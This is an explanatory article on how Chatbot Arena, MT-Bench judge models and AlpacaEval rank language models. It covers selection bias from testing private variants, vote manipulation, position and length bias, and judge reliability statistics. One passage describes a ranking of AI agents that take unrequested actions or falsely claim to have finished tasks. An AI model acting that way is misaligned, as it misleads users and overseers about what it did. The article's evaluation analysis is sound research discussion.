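That is a toy example, but retirement was common on Arena. The site had almost stopped including 205 of 243 public models in battles without announcing it, while its code listed only 47 as retired. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models.

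The matches must also connect all the models. However the models are split into two groups, some model in each group must have beaten a model in the other. For example, if no older model had ever beaten a newer one, the votes would not determine how far apart the two groups were. Retiring many models at once makes this more likely.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. A different version, named Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, had already taken second place on Arena. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) on 8 April, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental model to optimise for human preference. Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles and promised to add the downloadable version to the ranking.

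LMSYS, the research group that then ran Arena, had tried to prevent this by limiting the leaderboard to models that outsiders could use (LMSYS, 2024). Arena said Meta's interpretation of the policy did not match what Arena expected from developers.

People often preferred the experimental model's answers to those of other models. Those votes may have been sound, but a score applies only to the model that produced the answers. Further preference tuning can change how much people like a model without changing its name, so second place was poor evidence about the Maverick that people could download.

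Arena has since tightened its rules. To get a score at launch for a model that is still available only on Arena, a developer must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. These conditions were in force by 30 April 2026, the date of an earlier version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026).

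### Private tests and unequal access

Three weeks after the Maverick statement, a much wider dispute began. Singh and colleagues had analysed 2 million battles from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they disclosed this.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that developers could test unreleased models on Arena under anonymous labels and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 such variants before releasing Llama 4. Google tested 10 in the months the study sampled, and academic laboratories tested none. The paper described this as an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies.

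Arena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for. It said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. But Arena also promised that a future version of the policy would explicitly allow developers to test multiple variants. So the practice was not secret, but a small laboratory could easily have read the existing rules without realising it could enter ten versions of its model.

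Arena and the paper disagreed about open models' share of the data, mostly because they defined "open" differently. Arena objected that the paper's figure of 8.8% left out models whose weights are public but whose training data and code are not, and put the correct figure at 40.9%. The revised paper gives 29.7% for these open-weight models and 8.9% for fully open ones, a total of 38.6%, which is close to Arena's number. OpenAI and Google still received about 20% of battles each, more than all the fully open models combined.

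To see how much private testing could help, the researchers submitted the same model, Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling Arena. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena, which gave the lower score as 1054, pointed out that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped, so the scores did not indicate a difference in quality.

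Arena is right about that. Each score had a standard error of about 11 points, so the difference between them had a standard error of about 15. Two identical models would end up at least 17 points apart roughly a quarter of the time. But the researchers already knew the models were identical. They were concerned that a developer who can see both scores may publish 1069 and withdraw 1052, and so benefit from luck.

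### The best of ten equal variants

Suppose a developer submits ten copies of one model. Each copy's measured score is the true score plus an error, and the errors average zero. But the highest of the ten scores will usually have a large positive error. If the errors are normally distributed, that score is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true score.

The number of votes determines what this means in points. Against equally strong opponents, a win rate based on n votes has a standard error of 50/√n percentage points. Near a 50% win rate, each percentage point is worth about 7 Elo points. A thousand votes therefore give a standard error of 11 points, and 3,000 votes give about 6. (This ignores ties, which make the errors a little smaller, and uncertainty about the opponents' scores, which makes them a little larger.)

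| Equal variants tested | Average excess of the best score | With 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 standard errors | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 standard errors | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 standard errors | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 standard errors | 25 points | 14 points |

Arena's own simulation gave a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which agrees well with the last row. Singh and colleagues had suggested a much larger boost. In the latest version of their paper, a summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, but the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. Testing more variants from the same family can't give a smaller gain, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. Their later conference slides gave no figure in points.

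*Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical reply, objected that the result depended entirely on how much the researchers had assumed the variants would differ, and that they had chosen this amount arbitrarily. A gain of 100 points from ten variants would require the scores to have a standard deviation of 65 points, about ten times what chance produces with 3,000 votes. Most of such a gain would come from real differences between the variants, so the 50 and 100 points are poor estimates of how much luck alone inflates a score. Arena doesn't mind developers benefiting from real differences, because it thinks a benchmark should help them find their best model.

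A ten-point lead is worth about three places near the top of the leaderboard, where places are about 3 points apart, even though the leading model wins only about 51.4% of the time. Hays and colleagues treated Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the true ones and simulated votes with and without extra copies of each model. With one extra copy, some models gained seven places or more. The gains were larger on leaderboards with fewer votes per pair of models, such as those for coding and expert prompts. All the copies in the simulation were public, so the advantage did not depend on secrecy.

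The simplest remedy is to collect new votes. If Arena picks the winning copy, discards the votes that picked it and collects new ones, the error in the new score doesn't depend on the earlier luck and averages zero. If Arena keeps the old votes and adds the new ones, the excess from that luck shrinks more slowly. For example, a 10-point excess based on 3,000 old votes falls to 6 points after 2,000 new votes and to 1 point after 27,000.

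Arena's rules partly address this. In 2025, LMArena marked a score as provisional until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. Under the current policy, any model that was tested anonymously has a preliminary score until it receives enough fresh votes. The policy doesn't define "enough" or specify whether the old votes still count.

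Hays and colleagues proposed another remedy that needs no new votes. Every developer ranks its own models in advance, and no model may score higher than one its developer ranked above it. If a developer submits two copies of a model, and the one it ranked first scores 1052 while the other scores 1069, both end up with 1052. Submitting a second copy therefore gives the developer almost no advantage. But developers don't always know which of their models is best, and a wrong ranking can lower a good model's score. The researchers also describe a version that ignores the developer's ranking when there are enough votes to tell the models apart.

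### How few votes can change the leader

Luck affects the top of the ranking even when nobody tests variants. Huang and colleagues took 57,477 Arena votes from an older public dataset and found that removing as few as two would change the leader. In both, an early version of GPT-4 had lost to a much weaker model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th. Without those losses, it overtook another version of GPT-4 for first place.

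To find these votes, the researchers estimated how much each one contributed to the gap between two models' scores, removed the most influential ones and recalculated all the scores. Upsets have a large influence because a vote changes the scores more when its result was unlikely given those scores. They applied the same method to other collections of votes and, for comparison, to basketball games.

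| Data | Votes or games | Removals that changed the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

MT-Bench is a fixed set of 80 questions. Huang and colleagues think its expert judges and carefully written questions probably made its ranking sturdier. But it also compared only six models, so the leader may have been further ahead. The basketball result suggests that the size of the lead matters a great deal, because nobody doubts who won each game.

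In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) moved the lower model ahead by removing five votes from the same Arena data or reversing three. Moving it ahead by more than the margins of error took about 13 times as many changes on average. Random changes hardly affected the overall order of the models.

A few voters clicking the wrong button are very unlikely to change which model ranks first, because the errors would have to affect exactly the right votes. The result suggests that the top two models were practically tied and that first place was almost no evidence of which was better. Deliberate interference is a more realistic danger. Huang and colleagues cite work by Min and colleagues in which a few hundred manipulated votes, out of 1.7 million, significantly changed the top of the ranking.

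Publishing a margin of error for each model helps, but it doesn't show whether the leader is really the best. *The Leaderboard Lottery* explains that this depends on all the models at once, because the leader is whichever model scores highest after chance has affected every score. In its simulations of a leaderboard with answer keys, the reported winner was truly the best at most 58% of the time. A list needed between 8 and 35 models to have a 95% chance of including the best one. A simulation of Chatbot Arena showed the same kind of instability.

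*SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a study of leaderboards based on fixed tasks, reports that the overstatement of the winner's score shrinks with more data, but only as slowly as a margin of error does. It recommends that developers claim the best result only if their lead is larger than this overstatement.

### Tuning a model to the voters

Fresh votes won't remove a model's lead if voters really do prefer it. Suppose ten variants are equally accurate but one is chattier, and Arena's voters like that enough to give it a true advantage of 40 points, which would remain after a million fresh votes. This may have happened with Maverick, since Meta had customised the model for human preference. Such a gain counts as an improvement only if the model's eventual users want the same things as Arena's voters.

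Singh and colleagues tested how much a developer could gain by training on Arena's data. They trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model in the same way, except that 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples came from Arena battles. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size, on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena. As the share of Arena data increased, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7% to 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the three copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, respectively.

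Arena objected that the experiment did not show a gain on Arena itself, because a language model (GPT-4o) judged the ArenaHard answers and no person voted. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its ranking of models correlates very closely (98.6%) with Arena's. That is a good reason to use it for models in general, but the correlation might be weaker for a model trained on the same kind of prompts as the test. The experiment does show that training on Arena's data can greatly improve a model's answers to prompts like Arena's, as judged by GPT-4o. How much of this improvement would carry over to human votes is unknown.

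The researchers took the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the model had adapted narrowly to Arena. They may be right, but a model could also become more useful by answering people's questions more clearly, without knowing more exam facts. Open-ended prompts from outside Arena would have been a better test.

Arena's prompts are an unusual sample. In 2025 they could be no longer than 12,000 characters, which excluded long documents, and many users were developers. One public collection of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, so a model developer with one month's prompts can see some of the next month's test in advance. Arena's policy is to share conversations with the developers of the unreleased models it tests, to help them improve their models.

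Arena can adjust its scores for length and formatting, which removes some of the reward for superficial style, but it can't adjust for every taste. The pressure to please voters may also make models more alike. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026), which studies how such leaderboards affect companies' incentives and the diversity of their models, cites a result by Donahue and Raghavan that ranking by ordinary win rates can push developers towards similar models, whereas some weighted win rates encourage them to specialise. A model that serves a minority very well gains little in an average over all voters, even if those users would choose it every time.

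### What Arena ranks and sells now

Arena now covers more than chat. The Next Web (2026) reported in June that Arena ranked models on text, coding, vision, image generation and longer agentic tasks. In October it added an alignment ranking, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report. The ranking is based on whether a model takes actions the user did not request, attributes statements or facts to the wrong source, or falsely claims to have finished a task. In the preliminary results, several OpenAI models were near the top, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth. Whether an agent finished its task is a matter of fact, unlike most of what chat voters judge, but a user who relies on the agent's own report won't find out whether that report is true.

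Since September 2025, Arena has also sold evaluations to businesses and to the companies whose models it ranks. A January 2026 press release, *LMArena Raises $150 Million to Build the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation*, named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with. Roof and Drew added Microsoft in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. Its annualised revenue rose from $30 million in January to $100 million in June. In October, investors put in another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, and Arena described itself in the announcement as a neutral third party.

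Arena therefore has a financial reason to keep large developers happy. None of the studies above found that Arena had altered a score for a customer, and Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its votes, so outsiders can check part of the calculation. It is harder for them to check what happened before a model's release. Singh and colleagues recommended limiting the number of private variants (to three at a time, for example) and publishing all of their scores. Arena's current policy sets no such limit, and a developer can still test several variants anonymously, receive the results in private and withdraw the ones that do badly.

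## MT-Bench: how well model judges agree with people, and position bias

Collecting Arena's votes takes too long for a developer who wants to compare twenty versions of a model this week. A judge model is faster and costs very little. Soumik (2026) estimates in *Judging the Judges* that a comparison costs about a tenth of a cent with a cheap judge and 1.5 cents with a more expensive one.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), by the researchers who started Chatbot Arena, provides the best-known evidence that a model can stand in for a person. It reported that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. GPT-4 is obsolete as a judge, but later studies still cite the figure.

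### The 2023 study

MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, role-play, maths and coding. In one question, the model writes a travel post about Hawaii, then has to rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had not been tuned for conversation. 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs and cast about 3,000 votes.

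GPT-4 compared the same answers. The researchers instructed it to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity, and to ignore the order and length of the answers. It had to explain its comparison briefly before naming a winner or declaring a tie. It judged every pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time. The researchers counted a win only if the same answer won both times, and treated a changed verdict as a tie.

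The table gives the agreement on first-turn answers.

| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties left out | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| Ties counted | 66% | 63% | 33% |

The figure of more than 80% comes from the row without ties, which omits every case in which GPT-4 or the person declared a tie and every case in which GPT-4 changed its verdict after the swap. Together these made up 36% of the votes. With them included, GPT-4 and a person agreed about two thirds of the time, a kappa of roughly 0.49, compared with roughly 0.45 between two people. GPT-4 therefore matched the level of agreement between people on both counts, but that level was not very high.

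Agreement also rose from about 70% when the two models that wrote the answers were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was far better. A developer who compares two versions of the same model will usually see agreement near the lower end of that range.

When people disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its verdict. People found it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may help people judge better. But people may also have been swayed by a fluent explanation, and the study's results can't separate the two effects. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that a judge model's agreement with people is informative only to the extent that the human judgments are sound.

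### Why 85% agreement can go with a kappa of 0.48

Norman and colleagues repeated the test in March and April 2026 with 21 judge models from nine providers. They used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, and gathered about 541,000 judgments. They gave every judge the same prompt template and switched off or limited its reasoning where they could, so some judges might do better in ordinary use.

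On MT-Bench, the judges' raw agreement with people ranged from 78.8% to 85.1%, and their kappas ranged from 0.376 to 0.511. The highest raw agreement only matched GPT-4's result from 2023. Norman and colleagues call the gap between the two measures "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement. They write that chance agreement is about one third when the three verdicts (A, B and tie) are equally common, and that a raw agreement of 80 to 85% corresponds to a kappa near 0.48.

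That can't be right. For 85% agreement, the formula gives

kappa = (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.78

An agreement rate of 85% would give 0.48 only if chance agreement were 71%. If there were only two verdicts, both judges would have to favor the same one, each choosing it more than 80% of the time, to agree that often by chance.

The likely explanation is that the two measures cover different comparisons. The raw agreement leaves out pairs that people called a tie. The paper does not say whether kappa does too, but it lists tie as one of MT-Bench's three verdicts. The numbers make sense only if kappa includes ties. Soumik's results support this explanation. On 400 MT-Bench comparisons with ties counted, five judges with a simple prompt agreed with people between 58% and 66% of the time. The best set-up reached 71.0% with a kappa of 0.549, which implies chance agreement of 36%. With the same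 chance agreement, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to raw agreement of 67%, almost the same as GPT-4's 66% in 2023.

Including ties lowers agreement from 85% to about 67%, which accounts for about half of the 37-point gap. Correcting for chance accounts for the rest.

The paper's explanation also fails for the other two collections, where the average gap was about 24 points (JudgeBench) and 10 points (RewardBench). Balanced labels lower chance agreement, but Norman and colleagues say they raise it. With two equally common labels, kappa is twice the raw agreement minus 1, so the gap between them equals the share of verdicts the judge gets wrong. A judge that is right 90% of the time has a kappa of 0.80 and a gap of 10 points. The gap on RewardBench is small mainly because the judges do well there.

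The kappas on MT-Bench are low because judge models and people often disagree about which pairs are too close to call, not because most of the agreement was luck. The 85% covers only pairs on which a person picked a winner. The kappas also fall on both sides of 0.45, the kappa between two people in 2023. Even a judge that predicted the majority's taste perfectly would have a kappa well below 1 with individual voters.

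How much this affects a win rate depends on what the judge does when people see a tie. If it picks a winner roughly at random, the errors cancel out on average and only make the estimate noisier. If it always picks the longer answer, the errors bias the win rate toward the model that writes longer answers.

### Can the judge recognise a correct answer?

A judge that agrees with people may still be unable to follow an argument. GPT-4 sometimes missed mistakes it would not have made itself. One MT-Bench question stated that oranges cost more than apples and less than bananas, and asked whether bananas therefore cost more than both. GPT-4 answered correctly when asked separately, but when it judged two answers that both wrongly said "false", it called both accurate and praised one for being clearer. On ten maths questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer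 in 14 of 20 judgments. When it first solved each problem itself and then received its own solution as a reference, it did so in 3 of 20.

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* to test for this weakness. They had GPT-4o answer hard questions with known answers several times each. They kept only the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. This gave 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on maths and 42 on coding. (Norman and colleagues mistakenly list creative writing among the subjects.) Because the same model wrote both answers, a judge gets little help from differences in style. The method may put GPT-4o at a disadvantage as a judge, since it sometimes gets these questions wrong.

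The 21 judges differed far more on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. These are some of their kappas, with ranks in brackets.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1st) | 0.841 (2nd) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2nd) | 0.875 (1st) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5th) | 0.283 (20th) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 (7th) | 0.606 (9th) |
| GPT-4o | 0.451 (8th) | 0.309 (18th) |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.430 (17th) | 0.715 (5th) |
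| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.392 (20th) | 0.271 (21st) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.376 (21st) | 0.372 (16th) |

Most differences in rank on MT-Bench are too small to mean much. A kappa based on 2,391 independent comparisons would have a margin of error of about 0.03, and the true margin is probably wider because these comparisons come from only 80 questions. The judges ranked fifth to 16th lie within 0.033 of one another. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 look equally good on MT-Bench, although GPT-5.4 is much better at telling a correct answer from an incorrect one. On JudgeBench the margins of error are wider, up to about 0.1, but the differences between judges are also larger.

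In 2024, Tan and colleagues found that many strong models, when used as judges, picked the correct answer only slightly more often than they would have by guessing. The best judges of 2026 pick the correct answer about 95% of the time, which makes them more useful for checking reasoning. That accuracy doesn't measure whether they share people's taste in, for example, birthday poems, and progress on questions of taste has been much less visible.

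### What position bias looks like

One MT-Bench question asks about business etiquette in Japan. When GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B, it preferred whichever came first, each time explaining that the answer was more detailed and covered more topics. Neither explanation alone would reveal that the order had determined the choice.

Suppose a developer asks a judge to compare a new model with its predecessor on 100 prompts, always showing the new model's answer first. The new model wins 60 times, which looks like an improvement. The developer then swaps the order of the answers and reruns all the comparisons.

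| Winner with the new model first | Winner with the new model second | Prompts | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | New | 40 | Win |
| New | Old | 20 | Tie |
| Old | Old | 40 | Loss |

The new model wins only 40 times when its answers are shown second. On 20 prompts the judge chose whichever answer came first, so the developer counts these as ties. The win rate is then (40 + ½ × 20) / 100, or 50%, which shows no improvement.

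Researchers measure position bias in two ways. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the winner changes when the answers are swapped, which is 20% in the example. The slot preference is how far the win rate of the answer shown first is from one half, counting both orders. In the example, the answer shown first wins 120 of 200 comparisons, or 60%, so the slot preference is 0.10. Norman and colleagues call the slot preference "position bias".

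A judge can have a high flip rate and almost no slot preference. If it chose the first answer in both orders on ten of 100 prompts and the second answer in both orders on another ten, its flip rate would be 20% but its slot preference would be zero. Minimax M2.7 comes close to this.

| Judge | Slot preference, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Test-retest reliability, MT-Bench |
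|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.958 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.977 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% | 0.954 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.988 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 0.888 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.992 |

Over all 21 judges, the slot preference ran from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba. If there are no ties, the slot preference can't exceed half the flip rate, as in the example (0.10 and 20%), but Qwen 3 8B and several other judges exceed that limit. For Qwen 3 8B the limit would be about 0.095, half the published figure. Ties are a more plausible cause than the fact that Norman and colleagues measured the two quantities in separate runs, which is unlikely to double a number. If a tie counts as the first answer not winning, a judge that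 declares many ties will seem to have a slot preference even if it ignores the order. The flip rates are therefore probably the better guide. Qwen 3 8B also has the highest flip rate of the 17 judges tested for it on MT-Bench, so it still looks like the most order-dependent of them.

A careless set-up can hide position bias completely. Norman and colleagues describe a standard loader (the code that feeds the pairs to a judge) that always puts RewardBench's better answer first, so a judge that always picked the first answer would score 100%. Kappa would be zero for every judge because the correct label never varies. They therefore randomised the order, as RewardBench's own script does, and got kappas between 0.616 and 0.898.

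### Close pairs suffer most

Zheng and colleagues tested position bias by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asking a judge to compare the two similar answers. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, only 24% of the time.

In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) studied 15 judges and more than 100,000 comparisons, including answers from 30 models to the MT-Bench questions. GPT-4 was consistent on 82% of these more varied pairs. Across the judges, consistency was lowest when the two models were about equally good, and answer length had little effect on it.

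The link between small quality gaps and frequent flips comes partly from how they measured quality. They took a model's win rate against a fixed opponent, counted each flipped verdict as a tie, and used the distance from 50% as the quality gap. A judge that flips on every pair therefore produces a gap of zero, however much the answers differ in quality.

The conclusion is probably still right, since the JudgeBench results support it and don't have this problem. The two answers in each JudgeBench pair come from one model and often differ by a subtle error. The median flip rate was 17%, compared with 9% on MT-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are good at finding the errors, flipped less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, because a pair is close only for a judge that can't detect the difference.

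This is a problem for preference tuning because successive versions of a model tend to give similar answers. The order of the answers may therefore affect a judge's verdict most when a developer is checking whether the latest round of training helped.

Tests that use identical answers can miss position bias, because a tie is easy to recognise. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that their judges always declared identical answers a tie but were strongly biased when the answers were merely similar. Soumik calls position bias negligible in current models after finding a slot preference of at most 0.04 in five judges, but that test also used identical answers.

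### What judging both orders fixes

Judging every pair in both orders keeps position bias from favouring either model in the win rate, because each model's answer appears first equally often. Randomising the order does the same on average with half as many judgments, which is good enough for a large evaluation. In a small one, the new model might get the better position 60 times out of 100 by luck. When a developer judges both orders, the two verdicts on a prompt still count as one observation in the margin of error.

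Swapping the order of the answers does not make the judge better at detecting differences between them. If a careful reader preferred the new model's answer on 14 of the 20 tied prompts in the example above, the new model's true win rate would be 54%, and counting all 20 as ties would hide that small lead. A tie in the final results may mean that the judge rated the answers equal or that its verdict flipped when they were swapped, and reports should count the two cases separately. Shi and colleagues note that counting flips as ties is useful in practice but does not reduce the judge's underlying bias.

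Swapping the order of the answers also doesn't remove biases towards features of the answers themselves, such as length, bullet points, or having been written by the judge model. These biases favour the same answer in both orders, so the verdict will look consistent and can be mistaken for an unbiased one.

In Soumik's experiments, the effect of judging both orders depended on the labels. On MT-Bench, where people often declared ties, it raised agreement for all five judges, by between 0.7 and 4.7 points, though most of the gains were small enough to be chance. On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing, judging both orders lowered agreement for all five, by between 1.5 and 11.1 points. The correct verdict on LLMBar is never a tie, so every pair recorded as a tie because the verdict flipped counts as an error, whereas a single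 judgment would have been right on about half of those pairs. Soumik therefore advises against swapping the order on such material. That makes sense for labelling each pair, but the loss matters much less for an average win rate, because a tie still gives the better model half a win.

### Repeating the same judgment

Test-retest reliability is separate from position bias. Norman and colleagues measured it by giving each judge the same pairs three to five times and checking how well its verdicts matched, on the same scale as kappa. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero. Reliability averaged 0.944 on MT-Bench and 0.913 on JudgeBench.

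Qwen 3 8B had the highest reliability on MT-Bench, 0.992, and also the strongest position bias. Its JudgeBench kappa of 0.289 was the third lowest. It gave almost the same verdicts every time, but many of them depended on the order of the answers. A developer who checked only whether each judge gave the same verdict twice would have picked the one with the strongest position bias. Averaging its verdicts over many runs would not reduce the bias, which is nearly the same in every run.

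Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found a similar result with scores instead of comparisons. Two small judge models each scored 300 answers three times. They gave the same score all three times for 97% and 92% of the answers, but the correlations between their scores and people's were only 0.28 and 0.34. The answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model, so the result may not hold for text from modern models.

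Judges are less repeatable at higher temperatures, though studies differ on how much. Norman and colleagues cite work in which judges gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% at temperature 1. Shi and colleagues ran their judges three times at temperature 1 and recorded the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. For most judges it was above 0.85, and for GPT-4 it was 0.97. But a judge choosing at random between two options would average 0.75, because at least two of its three verdicts would always match. Claude-3-Haiku's score of 0.89 on MT-Bench therefore indicates much less consistency than it appears to.

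### How much the prompt matters

The wording of the prompt can also change a judge's verdicts. With the standard prompt, Claude-v1 chose whichever answer came first, in both orders, on 75% of the pairs. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the two assistants, that fell to 11%, and it chose whichever answer came second, in both orders, on 29%. Much of its apparent preference for the first answer was a preference for the name "Assistant A". Showing GPT-4 three examples of good judgments raised its consistency from 65% to 77.5%. The researchers still left the examples out of their main experiments, partly because they weren't sure that a more consistent judge would be more accurate.

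Soumik compared several prompts on newer judges. Asking Claude Sonnet 4 to analyse the answers step by step raised its agreement with people on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 65.2%, and on LLMBar from 74% to 87%. The same request barely changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's results. A prompt with five criteria to score lowered Llama 3.3 70B's agreement on LLMBar from 66.5% to 58.5%, but slightly improved it on MT-Bench. No prompt seems to be best for every judge, so a developer has to test the combination of judge and prompt that will be used.

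Soumik also cites JudgeSense, a benchmark of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. In side-by-side comparisons, eight of its nine judges reportedly always chose the first answer. This position bias is far worse than any in the 21-judge study, and suggests that the bias depends heavily on the set-up as well as on the model.

Researchers do not always give the judge the same task as the people it is supposed to replace. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at studies that used SummEval, a collection of summaries rated by people for fluency and other qualities. The human raters saw five summaries together and scored them from 1 to 5. Some studies asked judge models to score each summary separately, on scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and gave them different definitions of fluency or none at all. When such a judge disagrees with people, the difference in instructions may be the cause.

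Irrelevant information in the prompt can have a much larger effect. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, gave six older judge models 100 pairs of creative texts and added a made-up label after each text, dating it to 1950 or 2025. Swapping the labels changed how often a judge chose the first text by between 9 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) and 71 (Claude-3-Haiku) percentage points, always in favour of the text labelled as new. With 100 pairs, the smallest shifts could be partly due to chance, but the largest could not.

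Four of the six judges never mentioned the date when they explained their verdicts on the creative texts, and the other two mentioned it in at most 5% of cases. They gave ordinary reasons, much as GPT-4 had praised the detail of whichever etiquette answer came first. Reading a judge's explanations is therefore a poor way to look for bias. Swapping the order, names or labels and rerunning the comparison takes little more effort and shows directly whether the verdict changes.

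## AlpacaEval: how answer length distorts a win rate

AlpacaEval, which dates from 2023, is an automatic test that compares every chat model with the same baseline model on a fixed set of 805 instructions. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the version in use that year, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo as both the baseline and the judge. For each instruction, the judge compares the tested model's answer with the baseline's, presented in random order, and returns the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so the baseline scores 50% against itself.

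The designers randomised the order of the answers but did not correct for length, because people also tended to prefer longer answers in the human preference data. That was reasonable for a tool meant to guide the development of one model, Alpaca. But AlpacaEval later became a public leaderboard, and the length of a model's answers is one of the easiest things to change.

### One model at three lengths

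Dubois and colleagues ran several models with their usual prompt, with a request for as much detail as possible, and with a request to be as concise as possible without omitting anything necessary. The table gives the ordinary win rates and, on the right, the corrected ones explained below.

| Model | Detailed | Usual | Concise | Detailed, corrected | Usual, corrected | Concise, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
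| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.3% | 50.0% | 22.9% | 51.6% | 50.0% | 41.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 24.6% | 18.3% | 13.7% | 23.2% | 23.7% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 23.2% | 15.8% | 9.4% | 33.8% | 30.2% | 21.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 24.4% | 15.7% | 9.2% | 30.3% | 25.3% | 18.2% |

Changing one sentence in the prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own usual answers from 22.9% to 64.3%. That is a gain of about 310 Elo points, roughly as large as InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3. Claude 2.1 normally scored below Mixtral, but would have overtaken it by giving more detail. Some of these changes may be deserved, since a very short answer can omit something useful, but only the prompt differed between columns.

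### The length-controlled win rate

Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They first fitted a logistic regression, a formula that predicts the judge's verdict from three terms:

P(model beats baseline) = σ(model term + length term + instruction term)

Here σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model. The model term is the general difference in strength between the tested model and the baseline. The instruction term allows for the baseline being better at some instructions than at others. The length term is

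length term = φ × tanh(d / s)

where d is the tested model's answer length minus the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly the verdicts on this model depend on length. The function tanh flattens out. It is 0.76 when the answer is one standard deviation longer and 0.96 when it is two, and it never exceeds 1, so each further paragraph counts for less.

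The second step is to set the length term to zero, keep the other two terms, predict the verdict on each instruction again and average the predictions. As an invented example, suppose the model term is −0.5 and φ is 1, leaving out the instruction term. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the predicted chance of winning is σ(−0.5 + 0.76), or 56%. With the length term at zero, it falls to σ(−0.5), or 38%, so the model appeared to be ahead only because its answer was longer.

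The researchers estimated the difficulty of the instructions once, from all the models together, and fitted the other terms separately for each model, so adding a new model to the leaderboard doesn't change the old scores. Meaningless answers have sometimes scored highly in automatic evaluations, and the regression includes a safeguard against one form of this.

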